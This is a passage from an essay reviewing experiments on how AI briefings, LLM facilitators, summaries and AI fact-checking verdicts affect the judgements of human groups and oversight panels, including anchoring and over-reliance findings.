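Having the facts in writing does not always correct a wrong first preference, however. In Lightle's experiment, nearly all the students who kept their sheets had started with the wrong favourite, and every group still switched to the right one. The people in the Faulmüller experiment also had everything on paper, but three-quarters of them chose wrongly. The likeliest reason for the difference is that Lightle's facts were stated as amounts of money. People can easily decide that a professor who allows no interruptions in lectures is merely well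 organised, but they can't explain away a 50-cent deduction. Audit findings about an AI system are much more like the fact about the professor, because they too can be interpreted in different ways. Lightle and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment in which groups with all their information at hand succeeded every time.

The result on errors also points to a danger that the study did not examine. Students could correct each other's mistakes about shared ratings because they had all read the right ratings. When an AI briefing misreports a fact, every member reads the same error, and colleagues who check with each other will confirm it. Only someone who has seen the original or knows the matter from their own work can correct it.

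### How far the results carry

Most of these groups were students who met for a single session, while oversight committees often work together for years. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups of strangers were best at identifying the culprit in a criminal case when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when not everyone had all the clues. A long-standing committee may therefore do better than the students did when its members hold different facts, and so gain less from a briefing.

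The tasks were also short. Lightle's groups had five minutes to talk and couldn't ask for another document or come back to the question the next day. A board deciding whether to release a model can do both if it has the power to insist.

Participants usually knew that a right answer existed, which changes how a group behaves. *Discovery of hidden profiles by decision making groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) reports a murder mystery experiment in which 67% of groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case identified the murderer, compared with 35% of groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and they could only make a judgment. The groups that expected to solve the case paid more attention to the critical clues. Oversight panels nearly always have to make a judgment, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to them.

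The experimenters supplied every fact, so members had no knowledge of their own to contribute. The success of fully informed groups shows how much a perfect briefing could help a panel whose members know nothing beyond the file, but there would be little reason to appoint such a panel.

Finally, experimenters usually choose facts of similar weight, so that no single one settles the matter. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), for example, used 30 facts about three cities competing to host a sporting event. Of these facts, 25 were each considered a "dealbreaker" by fewer than 5% of raters. In real oversight, one report of a late diagnosis can outweigh a long list of savings. A member who alone holds such a fact has a fair chance of persuading the others, so scattered facts are less dangerous than in the laboratory. But because one fact can carry so much weight, leaving a single fact out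 of a briefing is more dangerous.

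## Experiments that put an AI into the group

*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, the Microsoft Research experiment about three host cities, tested whether an LLM can help a group pool scattered facts and decide better. Three other experiments from 2025 and 2026 also put an AI into a group that had to agree on something. In all four, the AI took part while the members talked, and none gave members an AI briefing to read before they met, so they test facilitators more directly than briefings. But a briefing is only useful if groups make good use of the facts it brings out, and these experiments provide a lot of evidence on whether they do.

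### More facts but no better decisions

In the cities experiment, groups of five had ten minutes in a text chat to choose a host for a sporting event. If each positive fact adds one point to a city's score and each negative fact subtracts one, Eldoron scored 6 on the full list of 30 facts, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. Each member saw only 14 or 15 of the facts. On every member's list, Myloria came first with 3 points and Eldoron had 1 or 2, so all five had reason to start with the same wrong favourite. Members could see their own list throughout the discussion, so forgetting, a problem in many older experiments, played little part.

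The experimenters randomly assigned the 281 groups to four conditions. Seventy groups had no help, and 71 saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. Another 70 had a sixth participant as a human facilitator, and the last 70 had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as facilitator. The human facilitators and GPT-4o received the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message about every 90 seconds and also answered when a member addressed it.

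Groups with GPT-4o raised 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so this comparison doesn't cover trained ones. Members did not write more messages, but their messages contained more facts. Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help and 47% of those with a human facilitator. GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, who may have found it awkward to call on a silent stranger.

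Yet only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help. The difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

Groups often raised enough facts to identify Eldoron as the right choice. If each group had added up the points for the facts mentioned in its own discussion, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of the groups without help would have chosen Eldoron. Groups therefore went wrong mostly after the facts had been raised. The extra facts raised in groups with GPT-4o hardly changed which city the evidence favoured, so the number of facts raised is a poor measure of how much an AI has helped.

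The experimenters also estimated how the facts raised in a discussion related to the group's choice. Each additional point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each additional point for Myloria with about half the odds. Groups seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria, the city everyone had liked at the start, as in the older experiments without AI. These are correlations, and the experiment was not designed to show what caused them.

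Whether Eldoron was the "right" choice also depends partly on what a participant values. The facts included comfortable breezes, a vibrant nightlife and volunteers eager to help, and participants were told only to choose on "reasonable criteria". Someone who cares more about volunteers than about breezes could sensibly prefer Myloria. The experimenters gave no group the full list of facts, so nobody knows how many fully informed groups would have chosen Eldoron. That number would be the upper limit on what any briefing could achieve in this case.

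### An AI that holds the whole file

GPT-4o could only draw out what members already knew. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave the AI the facts as well, so their experiment is the closest of the four to a test of briefings. German-speaking students played an airline's selection committee and chose among four pilots. The case had 40 facts, ten about each pilot. The best pilot had seven positive facts and three negative ones, and each of the others had four positive and six negative. Each student received one of three information sheets. Sixteen facts were on all three sheets, and each of the other 24 was on only one. The students had ten minutes to memorise their sheet, named a favourite, and then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes.

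Some teams could consult a chatbot called Alex on a laptop. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and the experimenters set it up to recommend a candidate as well as list facts. One version had all 40 facts, while the other replaced the third team member and had only the third information sheet.

| Who was in the team | Teams | Unshared facts mentioned | Chose the right pilot |
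|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 25 | 39% | 28.0% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 28 | 79% | 67.9% |
| Two people and an AI with one sheet of facts | 28 | 58% | 28.6% |

The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate, but it helped teams in three ways at once. It gave them the information they were missing. It put that information in writing for students who were otherwise working from memory, and Lightle and colleagues had already shown how much a written record alone can help. It also recommended the right pilot, so a team could succeed without weighing any facts, and 79% of teams followed the recommendation.

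Two comparisons hint at which of these mattered, but they suggest different answers. Of the 28 teams with the fully informed AI, 22 got it to produce the complete list of facts, and 18 of those chose the right pilot, compared with only one of the other six. The list may therefore have helped beyond the advice, although the teams that asked for it may just have been more careful. Faulmüller and colleagues had found that people who received the missing facts on paper after naming a favourite were right only 25% of the time. The students in this experiment had also named favourites, yet their teams did far better. The AI's recommendation is an obvious possible explanation, though the two tasks differed in other ways. A third version in which the AI listed every fact and recommended nobody would settle the question and be a good test of evidence-only assistance.

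The distinction matters a great deal for oversight. If the list helped the teams, the AI improved their own judgement, but if the recommendation helped them, they were relying on the AI's judgement and would presumably have adopted its mistakes too. The fully informed AI was set up to be right, so the experiment can't show whether a team would have caught an error.

The AI with one sheet of facts gave bad advice because its facts favored a wrong pilot. The teams didn't know how much information it had. They followed its recommendation 41% of the time and questioned it more often than teams with the fully informed version did. They also discussed the facts that only the AI held about three times as intensively as teams without AI did. None of this improved their decisions. Zercher and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted facts that no other person could confirm. The students did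 rate this version slightly less trustworthy than the fully informed one (3.2 versus 3.5 out of 5). The teams were also one person smaller, which could have affected the results.

Real briefings could easily be based on partial evidence too. An LLM given the vendor's test reports but not the hospital's incident log will still write a fluent briefing, and the committee may have no way to tell that evidence is missing. The students' scepticism kept them from doing worse than teams without AI, but it did not reveal what information they lacked.

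### A facilitator that argues the other side

The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a professorship, each rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The experimenters told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and checked that they understood this.

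| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group | **4** | 3 | 3 |

The three members therefore had reason to start with three different favourites, and one of them was right.

GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, served as the facilitator. Each time someone posted a message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: a summary of the ratings mentioned so far, a prompt to a quiet member, or an objection. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that response. When it objected, it named the candidate the group was settling on and argued for a rival. In a third of the groups everyone saw GPT-5's messages, in another third each member received private ones, and the rest had no facilitator.

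GPT-5 had access only to the ratings that members mentioned, so it couldn't identify the right candidate. It was told which topics were on each member's sheet. For example, the shared version was told that the second member had information about funding.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with a facilitator, whether the messages were shared or private. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from about 7 to 41 percentage points, but it does not overlap with the interval from the cities experiment, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments.

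However, a group counted as right only if all three members voted for candidate A, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Córdova and colleagues report this as odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75, which correspond to the following numbers of groups.

| Final votes | No facilitator | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
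| All three for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Half of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, compared with more than 80% of those with one. But unanimous groups were right only slightly more often with a facilitator (69%) than without one (65%).

The improvement is still real. Groups that would otherwise have split mostly settled on the right candidate, while a random pick would have been right a third of the time. That would help a jury that must be unanimous, but a panel that decides by majority might gain very little. For example, if two thirds of the split groups had a majority for candidate A, a majority vote would have been right in 66% of the groups without a facilitator and 69% of the groups with one.

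Sharing more facts explains only part of the improvement. Groups without a facilitator revealed an average of 1.7 of the six unshared ratings for the right candidate, A, compared with 1.9 in groups with private messages and 2.3 in groups with shared messages. Only the last of these was a significant increase. In some groups, at most one member had read or heard enough ratings to identify A as the clear winner. Of these groups, 25 of the 56 with a facilitator still voted unanimously for A, compared with 6 of the 28 without one. At least two members of each unanimous group therefore voted for A without enough information to identify A as the winner. They may have trusted the one member who had it. Members of facilitated groups did write about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice.

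That kind of trust worked well here because someone in each group started with good reason to favour the right candidate, but it would work badly for a panel whose most confident member had read a slanted document.

### Why one facilitator helped and the other did not

GPT-4o led groups to raise more facts but did not improve their choices. GPT-5 had a smaller effect on how many facts groups raised, yet it increased their success rate by 24 points. The two experiments differed in at least seven ways that could explain these results, and neither tested any of those differences separately. Every explanation is therefore conjecture, although older experiments without AI support some of them.

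| Difference | Cities | Professorship | Support from experiments without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First favourites | Same wrong city for all | Three candidates, one of them right | Strong: groups with different favourites do better |
| Group size | Five | Three | Weak: larger groups dwell more on shared facts |
| Criterion | "Reasonable criteria" | Most exceptional ratings | Moderate: groups do better if they believe the case has a solution |
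| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for a right group choice | Little: a prize did not rescue people who had already picked a favourite |
| Objection | None | Argued case for a rival | Moderate: a human devil's advocate improved decisions |
| What the AI knew | Nothing about members' information | Which topics each member could speak to | Moderate: groups do better when they know who the experts are |
| Measure of success | Majority report of the group's choice | Unanimous vote | Not applicable |

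The measure of success is the easiest difference to check against the published numbers. In the cities experiment, 254 of the 281 groups were unanimous about what they had decided, so a facilitator had almost no room to increase agreement. In the professorship experiment it had plenty of room, and most of the improvement came from increased agreement. If both experiments had counted majorities among members' own votes, their results might look much more alike.

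Of the other differences, the criterion probably matters most. In the city experiment, at most 37% of the GPT-4o groups whose facts pointed to Eldoron made the right choice, even assuming that every group that chose Eldoron had such facts. In the professorship experiment, when the ratings mentioned in the discussion made A the clear winner for all three members, 70% of groups voted for A unanimously. A rule to count exceptional ratings leaves little room for first impressions to affect how members interpret the facts. It also makes summaries far more powerful. GPT-5 had instructions to list how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, so its summary came close to calculating the answer. GPT-4o also kept a scoreboard, but nobody had told the groups that the score should decide their choice.

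Members' initial favourites are the other leading explanation. In the city groups, Eldoron could win only if members gave up the choice they all shared. In the professorship groups, one member had reason to support the right candidate from the start. The pilot experiment fits this explanation. Six of the seven successful teams without AI included someone who had favoured the right pilot beforehand, as did all eight successful teams with the partly informed AI. These are correlations, but they agree with the findings of Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, who deliberately varied members' favourites.

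The objection is the most interesting feature for anyone designing a panel, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. Córdova and colleagues always combined it with summaries and prompts. In groups with shared messages, about three quarters of participants saw an objection and nearly all saw a summary, so the summaries might explain all of the benefit. Researchers could easily rerun the professorship case with one kind of message at a time, or the cities case with a counting rule.

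Until somebody does, the cities experiment is probably the better guide for most oversight panels. A hospital committee has no rule for weighing three late diagnoses against a given amount of savings. Its members are paid the same whatever they decide, and they may all have read the same vendor announcement. The main exception is a panel whose members come from different professions and start out disagreeing. A facilitator could help such a panel reach a decision, but the chair should still record the initial disagreement, since the final vote may not show it.

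### How a neutral facilitator can shift a decision

A facilitator can also affect what a group decides without recommending anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) examined this at Google DeepMind. In the main study, 225 groups of three divided donations among charities over three rounds, with three different charities each time. In every round, the members privately divided the money, discussed it for five minutes and privately divided it again. The charities received $7,200 in real money across this study and a smaller one, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where it went.

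Each group had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, in random order. In one, Gemini mainly summarised the discussion. In the other, it looked for problems such as one-sided participation or hasty agreement, and responded with questions and prompts. Its instructions in both rounds were to be neutral and not to introduce its own ideas.

Neither version of the facilitator significantly improved agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summaries and 7.1 with the questions. There was hardly any room for improvement, since more than half of the groups without a facilitator finished the discussion in complete agreement. This result is weak evidence about groups with a real conflict.

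The allocations did change, though. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower when Gemini asked questions, and 3.8 points lower when it summarised, than when people talked without it. Shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that Gemini turned individual proposals into anchors by repeating them. A transcript from their smaller study, which compared three models, shows how this might happen. The group had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member suggested 40%, 40% and 20%. Another had given 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans' charity, but offered to change. Gemini restated both proposals as exact splits, and the first member said that 50% each would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50%,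 50% and 0%, though it also invited someone to argue for a small share for the orphans. This made a tentative remark the group's working proposal, so anyone who disagreed had to object to it. The group settled on giving the orphans' charity nothing.

A little arithmetic shows why measures of agreement can miss this. Suppose that members' preferred shares for a charity average $m$, the facilitator repeats one member's proposal $a$, and everyone moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards it. The new average is

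$$m + w(a-m).$$

If three members want to give a charity 30%, 25% and 5%, the average is 20%. If the facilitator repeats the 5% and everyone moves 30% of the way towards it, the average drops to 15.5%. If the facilitator repeats the 30% instead, the average rises to 23%. The gap between the highest and lowest member shrinks from 25 points to 17.5 in both cases, so the members appear equally close to agreement even though the charity's average share is about 50% higher in the second case. The formula also predicts larger shifts where members' proposals are further apart, which matches the pattern across charities.

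There is still little evidence for this explanation. The researchers had planned to study agreement, preferences and the course of the conversation, and their analysis of individual charities was exploratory. Nine charities and two kinds of facilitator gave 18 comparisons, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising. The result for the Global Fund for Women was strong enough (p < 0.001) to survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. But the explanation comes from reading transcripts, and it doesn't easily explain why the facilitator that mostly asked questions produced a larger shift than the one whose main job was to repeat what people had said. An experimenter could test the explanation properly by having the facilitator restate randomly chosen proposals.

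It is also unclear whether the groups made worse decisions. Nobody can say what the right share for a charity is, and a facilitator's questions might lead people to think again for good reasons. The worry for oversight is accountability. Suppose a committee must decide how many missed brain bleeds per thousand scans to tolerate, and a facilitator keeps returning to the only number anyone has mentioned. The minutes would show a neutral facilitator and a unanimous committee. To notice the influence, someone would have to compare the decision with those of similar committees that had no facilitator, which this study could do but a real organisation usually can't.

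A briefing could do the same by quoting one stakeholder's proposed threshold. The effect might be stronger, because members would see the number before forming their own view, but none of the four experiments tested that.

### Feeling included and being included

In the charity study, many participants thought the AI facilitator helped everyone take part. When explaining why they preferred a round with a facilitator, 90 of those who chose the summarising version and 106 of those who chose the questioning version mentioned inclusivity. It was a common reason, though another came up more often in both groups. Nobody who preferred the round without a facilitator mentioned inclusivity or feeling heard.

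The transcripts do not show more equal participation with the facilitator. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages that each of the three members wrote. It was practically the same without a facilitator (2.22), with summaries (2.39) and with questions (2.14). Members wrote slightly fewer messages when Gemini was present, about 14 per round instead of 15. The ratings that participants gave after each round did not show more inclusion either. They rated how far they felt heard at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The impression of greater inclusion appeared only in the reasons people gave for liking the facilitator.

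Counting messages is a crude measure, because a facilitator might get people to listen to a quiet member without changing how often that member writes. But some facilitators wrote far more than the people in their groups. In the smaller study, where Gemini had only minimal instructions, it wrote an average of 539 words in a five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 579 words, while the people wrote 100. Participants preferred both models to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote 226 words and left people slightly more room to write.

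The cities experiment found the opposite mismatch. GPT-4o got more members to contribute facts, but participants did not rate their own contribution or influence on the decision any higher than those in the other groups did. Some members liked being called on, while one felt "singled out". A panel that relied on its members' impressions would have missed this gain in participation, and might have credited Gemini with a gain that the transcripts do not show.

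Members' preferences are no better a guide to accuracy. In the professorship experiment, participants rated the facilitator that addressed the whole group higher than the one that messaged members privately on all eight questions, and significantly higher on seven. Some who received private messages disliked that each member was reading something different. With each version, 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate.

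## Experiments on how summaries and AI verdicts anchor individual judgement

Panel members read a briefing alone before discussing it. In the experiments closest to this situation, people individually judge something after seeing a number, a summary or an AI's verdict. These experiments measure anchoring and over-reliance more precisely than the group studies do, but participants don't hear colleagues disagree.

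### A sentence from a roll of the dice

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, ran a similar experiment on legal professionals. Junior lawyers read the file on a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, wrote the result on their own questionnaire and passed sentence. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give either three or nine months on probation. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research, reports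 that 79% of the lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision. Their sentences still followed it, averaging about five months after the low roll and about eight after the high one, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*. The Decision Lab's chart labels these figures as years, but they must be months, since no sentence in the experiment exceeded twelve months.

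Judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years in the profession also gave longer sentences after a high demand, even though their instructions described the demand as random. According to Englich, experienced judges in these studies were as biased as the juniors and felt much more certain of their sentences.

Anchoring in general has replicated well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for publication bias. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2024 study in which anchoring was again robust and warning people about it made no difference. The explanation is less certain. One theory is that people who consider whether an anchor could be right think of facts that fit it. FORRT's *FLoRA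 Replication Atlas* records that Harris and colleagues failed to replicate a key result for this theory in 2019.

In their meta-analysis of legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found somewhat weaker anchoring effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. They also write, in a passage that Palo Alto University quotes, that a defendant who answers a high demand with a low figure only partly offsets the demand's effect.

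The meta-analysis of 2,601 results also suggests that a number has little or no effect on people who merely happen to see it. The judges and prosecutors, however, had to say whether the demand was too low, too high or just right before they passed sentence. A figure in a briefing's footnote may therefore have little effect, but panel members who have to answer "Is an accuracy of 94% acceptable?" face much the same task as the judges and prosecutors did.

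A briefing also differs from a die because its figures usually carry information. Panel members should shift their judgement towards a sound accuracy figure, and anchoring does harm only if they shift further than the figure justifies. This makes harmful anchoring harder to measure with realistic material.

### AI summaries and the order of reading

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

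On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The two summary groups therefore differed by almost 0.8 points, although both had the same twelve results. The summaries only repeated facts already on the page, and people who saw one did not spend longer reading. Selecting one side's facts and showing them twice was enough to shift the ratings.

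Where the summary appeared mattered less than whether there was one. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, by 0.26 points for harms and a statistically insignificant 0.15 for benefits. Its position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. Panel members should be harder to sway on their own subject, but a disability specialist reading about a model's training data is about as unfamiliar with the topic as someone looking up raw milk.

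The experiment was somewhat artificial because participants couldn't click on the results and had no decision to make. It also included no balanced summary, so it can't show whether one would leave attitudes unchanged.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order more directly. Their 278 participants considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the seller's description first. Some then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, while the others read the reviews before the summary. The researchers had rewritten Amazon's summaries into positive and negative versions, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

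A summary moved opinions by an estimated 0.89 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by 0.39 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews moved opinions by about the same amount whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, opinions moved more towards the reviews.

A negative summary that came first lowered opinions by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. This may be partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made people like the products, so their opinions had little room to rise. If the same asymmetry held in oversight, it would be fairly reassuring, because a committee would at least register an early paragraph about late diagnoses.

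The effect of order doesn't prove that people were irrational. A summary should influence people less when it comes second, because they learn little from it after reading the reviews. If the first text had a lasting anchoring effect, people who read the same two texts in different orders would end up with different opinions. Wang and colleagues instead analysed how much each text changed people's opinions.

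Wang's results are still more encouraging than those of Faulmüller and colleagues, whose participants mostly stuck with a wrong first choice even after they had received every fact on paper. This is probably because Wang's four reviews were easy to interpret, since they all praised the product or all complained about it. If panel members open the original documents, and these are as short and clear-cut as the reviews, they can probably displace a briefing's first impression.

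Readers also misjudge what influenced them. The summary influenced people more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. The junior lawyers who called the dice irrelevant made the same kind of mistake. If a chair asks members whether the briefing swayed them, their answers are weak evidence.

### Ten conditions for checking an AI's facts

People who check an AI's output are closer to an oversight panel than shoppers are. In the most informative experiment on them, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in answer to users' questions. Careful human raters had established whether each sentence was accurate, and everyone else had to judge this for themselves.

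The researchers first built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Ordinary online participants without help judged 75.1% correctly on their own and 80.6% by majority vote. People did better than the AI only where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time.

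Jain and colleagues next tested which kind of help would make people better at these hard cases. One group worked without AI help, and nine others each saw a different version of the AI's output. Everyone could search the web. The table gives seven of the ten conditions, with individual accuracy where reported.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall, compared with no help |
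|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | – |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | Better (73.3%) |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse | No clear change |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
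| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence-only assistance (third row) was the only version that improved overall accuracy. It helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. The full output helped even more when the verdict was right, but it made people significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

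Neither a bare verdict nor reasoning without a verdict caused significant over-reliance. People over-relied on the AI when a verdict appeared with an explanation or a confidence score. This complicates the common view that an AI should always explain its recommendations. Jain and colleagues favour the interpretation that a finished argument with citations is much easier to accept than to challenge, whereas someone who sees only quotations has to work out what they imply.

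The paper also raises another possible explanation. It sorted the cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, without checking the quality of the quotations. An AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good sources, and in such cases evidence-only assistance removes the conclusion and keeps the sources. Evidence-only assistance would be much less safe with an AI that reasons well from badly chosen sources.

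A little arithmetic shows how a persuasive verdict can leave average accuracy unchanged. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $g$ the gain in people's accuracy on those cases, and $\ell$ their loss on the others. The help raises average accuracy only if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,\ell.$$

On the 280 hard sentences, $q$ was about 0.6. The full output with a confidence score raised accuracy from 71% to 84% when the AI was right, so a loss of about 19 points when the AI was wrong would cancel the gain. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the gain and loss stayed the same, average accuracy would rise by about 11 points. An organisation that tested this kind of help on ordinary cases would find it very effective, even though its reviewers had become much worse at their job of catching the AI's errors.

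### What the combined system gained

Giving the 280 hard sentences to unassisted people raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is small because those sentences are a small part of the set:

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points.}$$

With evidence-only assistance, majority votes were right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, and accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%. This result is notable because combinations of people and AI seldom beat the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two.

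This system would also have left more than half of the AI's errors unreviewed. By the same arithmetic, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, which leaves roughly 125 errors that no person would have been shown. A hospital committee that reviews only the scans its AI system is unsure about would miss errors in the same way, and so would a panel that checks only the points its briefing flags because the LLM finds them doubtful.

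The last two percentage points of improvement may not be entirely due to the evidence. The round that produced the 91.3% was open to anyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had more practice than the unassisted people whose judgements produced the 89.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and their third round of experiments shows how much practice can matter. By then, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the hard cases, evidence-only assistance no longer gave them a significant advantage, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now lowered their overall accuracy.

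Members of a standing committee are probably more like the practised raters than the new ones. This is a reason not to give them an AI's verdict, but a weaker reason not to give them quotations. The raters had one sentence to check and spent about four minutes on it, so the main thing they could lack was skill. A committee with a 300-page file lacks time, even if its members are practised.

### Showing people more than one answer

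Because a single verdict pulls people towards it, researchers have tried showing two. In AI safety, this is called debate, where two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The last row of the table shows a one-round version, in which people saw one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

People who saw AI arguments for both sides did not over-rely on either, but they gained nothing when the AI was right, and they did significantly worse overall than people with evidence-only assistance. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next-longest version. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides. A longer debate with a better-trained model might help more. But a busy panel member who receives two opposed briefings could easily react the same way.

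Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got a somewhat better result from opposed arguments, but against a different comparison. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The 192 participants correctly believed that the AI was right most of the time. Each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. They first answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Half read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the chat.

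After the chat, participants were right 71% of the time, well above their unaided 55% but significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. They had committed to a first answer before seeing any AI output, but this did not give them enough independence to outperform the AI.

Reading arguments for both sides reduced the AI's influence. People who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the AI's answer, while people who didn't raised those odds fivefold. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Across all questions, their improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, and their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate than the other group's.

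The two experiments' results are compatible because they used different comparisons. Recchia and colleagues compared opposed arguments with a single AI answer and found that the arguments protected people from the answer's influence. Jain compared them with no AI at all and found that they did not improve people's judgement. A panel that will receive an AI's recommendation anyway may therefore benefit from also receiving the case against it, though a panel that could do without the recommendation has less to gain.

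In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a third variant, in which GPT-5-mini gave people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception, and people received this help on those where the model had little confidence. On 122 of these low-confidence questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

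The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance under the stricter definition used for Jain's results, because people did no worse with the help than alone, even where the model was wrong. The model was wrong on most of these questions, so the 5.3 points, if they are real, account for about a third of the overall improvement. But the help did little to improve people's ability to catch errors, which is what an overseer needs most.

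Participants also tended to anchor on the first of the two answers and discount the second, even when the second was right. A briefing that sets out the case for a system and then the case against it may have the same problem. An organisation could easily give half the panel members one order and half the other, which would at least stop the order from pushing everyone in the same direction.

### Who catches the errors

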